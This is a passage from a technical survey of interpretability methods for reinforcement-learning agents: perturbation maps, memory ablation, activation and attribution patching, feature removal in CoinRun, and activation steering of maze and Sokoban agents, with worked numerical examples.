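The first task is to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there by applying torque. The task is symmetric, and its starting conditions are random. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and measured the return over the remaining steps. They tried 100,000 sets of shifts for each of two policies, with 100 episodes per set.

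The τ map for Policy A separated episodes in which the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise from those in which it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. The policy earned more in the first kind, and a direct comparison of the two starting areas confirmed the difference. This finding comes from the starting positions rather than the shifted torque, but the comparison is still a fair experiment on the starting side because the environment chose the side at random. Since side and direction went together, it doesn't show that swinging clockwise would also be better from the left. Testing that would require starting the pendulum on the left and forcing it to swing clockwise. An earlier version of the method, limited to linear maps, did not detect this difference.

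The finding for Policy B does rest on shifted actions. The policy's ω map indicated that more negative torque would raise the return, especially later on. Recordings showed that this was because the policy often failed to hold the pendulum upright, let it tip over in the positive direction, and then pushed it through a full turn to bring it back up. More negative torque at the top should prevent the fall. The linear version also indicated that more negative torque would help. Adding that torque in new episodes would directly test whether the pendulum stays up.

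The second task uses a simulated robot arm with eight air-powered muscles, which has to hit table-tennis balls back to a target. The τ map linked high returns to swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low returns to swinging forward too early. It also linked low returns to balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. Of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner side.

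The patterns in the ball's position show which balls are hard for this robot. They cannot come from the shifts, since the robot's movements don't affect the ball before contact. The patterns in the swing are harder to interpret, because both the shifts and the incoming ball affect how the arm moves. If some balls make the robot swing early and are also hard to hit back, early swings will go with low returns even if the timing doesn't cause them. Launching the same ball repeatedly with different shifts to the muscles would separate the effect of the swing from that of the ball.

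## Intervening on the agent's internal state

Researchers can also change the numbers a network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action, including the memory that some agents carry from one frame to the next.

### Influence carried by memory

Greydanus and colleagues make their blur maps without changing the agent's memory, so the maps can miss influence that the memory carries. Their agents' memory is an LSTM, which keeps a list of numbers and updates it at every step.

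Suppose a Pong agent's memory holds an estimate of the ball's height, and the agent moves its paddle to that height. At each step the network computes

new estimate = 0.2 × height in the current frame + 0.8 × old estimate

If we lower the ball by 10 pixels in the current frame only, the paddle's target falls by 2 pixels. The target falls by 6.7 pixels if we lower the ball in the last five frames, and by 10 if we lower it in every frame. Half the squared change is 2 in the first case and 50 in the last. A map of the current frame gives the value of 2, which is correct for that frame but leaves out most of the agent's reliance on the ball.

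To measure the role of memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank all the numbers in the LSTM's memory by 1 per cent and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball met the paddle. In Space Invaders, its role was less clear. The Pong result fits the idea that the memory already contains the ball's path, but they point out that the policy might be most sensitive to any change at that moment. Shrinking the signal from the current frame by 1 per cent at the same steps would test this.

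The test can also miss memories with opposite effects, because it shrinks them all together. If the logit is 3m₁ − 3m₂ and both remembered values are 1, shrinking both equally leaves the logit at 0, although erasing m₁ alone would lower it by 3. The test also can't show what the memory contains. Finding that out requires changing specific parts of the memory in specific ways.

### Copying a value from another run

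Activation patching replaces one of a network's internal values, or activations, with the value from another run. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs and records the activation in each, a in the first run and a′ in the second. They then repeat the first run, overwrite a with a′, and let the later layers recompute. The effect on an output M is

Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

The replaced part can be a single neuron or a whole layer, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes.

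If the two inputs differ only in the position of the ball, patching measures how much of the ball's effect passes through the chosen activation. Changing the input alone cannot show which activations carry the effect. Suppose an obstacle on the road switches two internal units, h₁ and h₂, from 0 to 1, and the logit for braking is 2h₁ + h₂. Adding the obstacle to the image raises the logit by 3. Copying only h₁ from this run into the run with a clear road raises it by 2, and copying only h₂ raises it by 1.

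The effects of separate routes don't always sum to the total effect. If the logit is the larger of h₁ and h₂, copying either unit's value from the obstacle run into the clear-road run raises the logit by 1, the full effect of the obstacle. But copying either unit's value from the clear-road run into the obstacle run doesn't change the logit, as with the car's two redundant obstacle sensors. Patching in only one direction would therefore make each unit look either decisive or irrelevant, depending on the direction.

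Patching also gives a more informative test of memory. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes agents that typically took about 250 steps to settle into a solution. When the researchers started an episode with the memory from an agent that had already settled, the typical time fell to about 50 steps. It stayed at 50 when they kept only the directions in the memory that a correlation analysis had ranked highest and randomised the rest. Randomising those top directions and keeping the rest brought it back to about 250, which shows that the benefit came from specific contents of the memory.

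*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies patching to robots, replacing the signals that pass from a robot's vision-language model to the part that generates movements. It uses the same random noise in the patched and unpatched runs, so any shift in the robot's trajectory must come from the patch.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every activation separately takes one extra run per activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the two original runs and one backward pass, using the first-order approximation

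Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

Like the gradient approximation to a blur score, this fails when the slope changes between a and a′. Suppose a logit is 2 × max(0, a − 1), and the activation a is 0.5 in one run and 3 in the other.

| Patch | Slope at the start | Estimated change | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 → 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 → 0.5 | 2 | −5 | −4 |

The first estimate misses the effect completely, and the second exaggerates it.

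Researchers have compared the estimates with actual patching in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak relationship between the two (R² = 0.27), and the estimated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of real effects. One component of GPT-2 ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by the estimate. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of such misses, saturation in the network's attention layers and cancellation between positive and negative effects.

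Zhang and Wang improve the estimate by adding a term for the curvature of the output:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a and H is the table of second derivatives. If the output is a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the first term gives 4 and the second adds 4, for the correct total of 8. On one GPT-2 task, the correction reduced the error from 18 to 12 per cent, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3 per cent. In another model, applying the correction in a single step raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent because the patch was too large for the approximation.

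This correction assumes a smooth output. In the table above, the second derivative is zero at both starting points, so the correction would change neither estimate. Many game-playing networks consist largely of ReLUs, which have the same kind of sharp bend. Integrated gradients can account for the bend because it averages the slope along the path. From 0.5 to 3 the average slope is 1.6, and 1.6 × 2.5 gives the correct change of 4.

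Another option is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors to adjust the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) reduced the error in one language model by 17 to 26 per cent this way, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. None of these comparisons involves a game-playing policy, so the errors could be quite different in size for one.

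### Blinding an agent to one kind of obstacle

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used gradients to interpret an agent's internal features, then edited the network to test their interpretation. They trained the agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. Its network has no memory and receives a single 64×64-pixel image, with the agent's velocity painted in the corner.

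The researchers applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, using a baseline of all-zero activations. The scores measured how much each activation contributed to the value estimate, which in this game is roughly the probability of reaching the coin. They grouped the scores into a few features and looked at the images where each feature was strongest. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws, and others to enemies moving left.

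This can show what the network mistook an object for. At one point the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent because a yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. A heat map over the image could show that the shape affected the estimate, but not that the network treated it as a coin.

To test these interpretations, Hilton and colleagues changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored one feature. If v is the feature's direction among the activations, the edit has the same effect as replacing each activation vector a with

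a − v (v · a) / ‖v‖²

Each feature nearly matched a single channel, so the edit in effect switched off one channel. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
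| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made the agent hit buzzsaws without measurably harming its other abilities. The second edit was less precise. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but collisions with right-moving enemies rose from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent. Enemies can change direction, so the agent may have failed to detect some of them while they were still moving left.

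The last row shows how much of the buzzsaws' influence the edit removed. Making buzzsaws invisible added 31.8 percentage points to the failure rate, and removing the feature added 12.4 points, 39 per cent as much. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The edits confirm what the features detect and that the agent's behaviour depends on them, but not the individual attribution scores, some of which had an unexpected sign. Hilton and colleagues suggest this can happen when features occur together. For example, if coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, a network can add 1 per cent to the value for each, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. The total is the same, but the wall's score is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

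The method also depends on finding features that people can interpret. Two of the researchers judged 4 to 53 per cent of the features interpretable in agents trained on only 100 levels, compared with 70 to 96 per cent in agents trained on 100,000 levels. They describe these ratings as subjective and noisy.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studies an agent that learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, much like the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin.

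A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with the activations from a different maze, and checked whether the agent's most probable action changed at the squares where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese. The 11 per cent suggests that they also carry some other information, or that mixing two mazes disturbs the network.

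Next the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect by calculating the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target. For two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In small mazes the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. The edits worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the corner.

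Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the cheese must also influence the agent by routes outside the 11 channels, as the buzzsaws did in CoinRun.

### Changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that was given no model of the game to plan with. The agent's three LSTM layers each store 32 numbers for every square of the board.

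They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better with the agent's memory as input than with the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

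A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also tested whether the agent uses it. A probe scores class k, such as "left" or "never", as wₖ · g, where g is the memory at one square. To make the memory represent that class more strongly, they added the probe's own weights:

g′ = g + wₖ

Adding wₖ to g raises the score by ‖wₖ‖². For example, with g = (1, 2) and wₖ = (0.5, −1), the score rises from −1.5 to −0.25.

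The experiment used levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. The intervention added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. In half of the levels, it had to make the agent itself walk the long route, and in the other half, it had to make the agent push a box along it. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Random vectors of similar size served as the baseline.

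| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important control because they redirected the agent in about 30 per cent of cases. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. Results for the random vectors also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points across five sets. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the probe vectors did much better than the random ones, especially in the third layer.

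The edits show that the agent follows the route stored in its memory. Bush and colleagues also claim that it evaluates routes before choosing one, but the evidence for this is more indirect. They show examples in which the decoded route changes after running into an obstacle, and the decoded plans become more accurate when the agent has to wait five steps before moving.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a Sokoban network's weights form such plans. They found that particular channels hold the future moves, and that the weights between them extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace it.

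Jenner and colleagues used the same combination of probes and edits on the chess program Leela. According to *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), they found that Leela represents the best move several turns ahead, and that in some positions its output depends on that representation.

Information that a probe can read from an agent's internal state may not affect its actions. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. A probe can read from the model's internal state whether X or O is to move. The researchers pushed this state from X towards O at six layers and with different strengths, but the model never switched to the other player's moves. Very large random changes did disrupt its output, so the edits were reaching the computation. The model may track whose turn it is in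 some other form, or may not use that information when choosing a move.

### Whether the edited state could occur in play

An edited activation can be as unrealistic as a blurred image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that even a value from a real run may not fit the rest of the network's state. If two internal units are always equal during play, copying only one of them from another run can have a large effect that comes entirely from the mismatch between them. Masking one of the two paddle pixels can cause the same problem.

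Another experiment by Mini and colleagues includes both natural and unnatural states. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. If an activation is 4 with cheese and 1 without, its entry in the vector is 3. Subtracting the vector from the activations with cheese gives 1, the value the network would have without cheese. Adding it gives 7, which may never occur. The subtraction is exact only at the agent's starting square, where they computed the vector. Subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

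Attribution patching would predict that these edits have equal and opposite effects on the logits, so it would be wrong about at least one of them unless the agent was already almost certain to head for the cheese. An edit can still work when it puts the agent in an unnatural state. For example, adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there.

Setting an activation to +5.5 raises the same problem, since the researchers chose that value by trying several in one maze. The result proves that this activation can redirect the agent, but not that real cheese redirects it in the same way. One could put real cheese at the target, record the activations in the later layers, and compare them with those the edit produces. If they differ greatly, the edit may be steering the agent through a mechanism it doesn't use in normal play.
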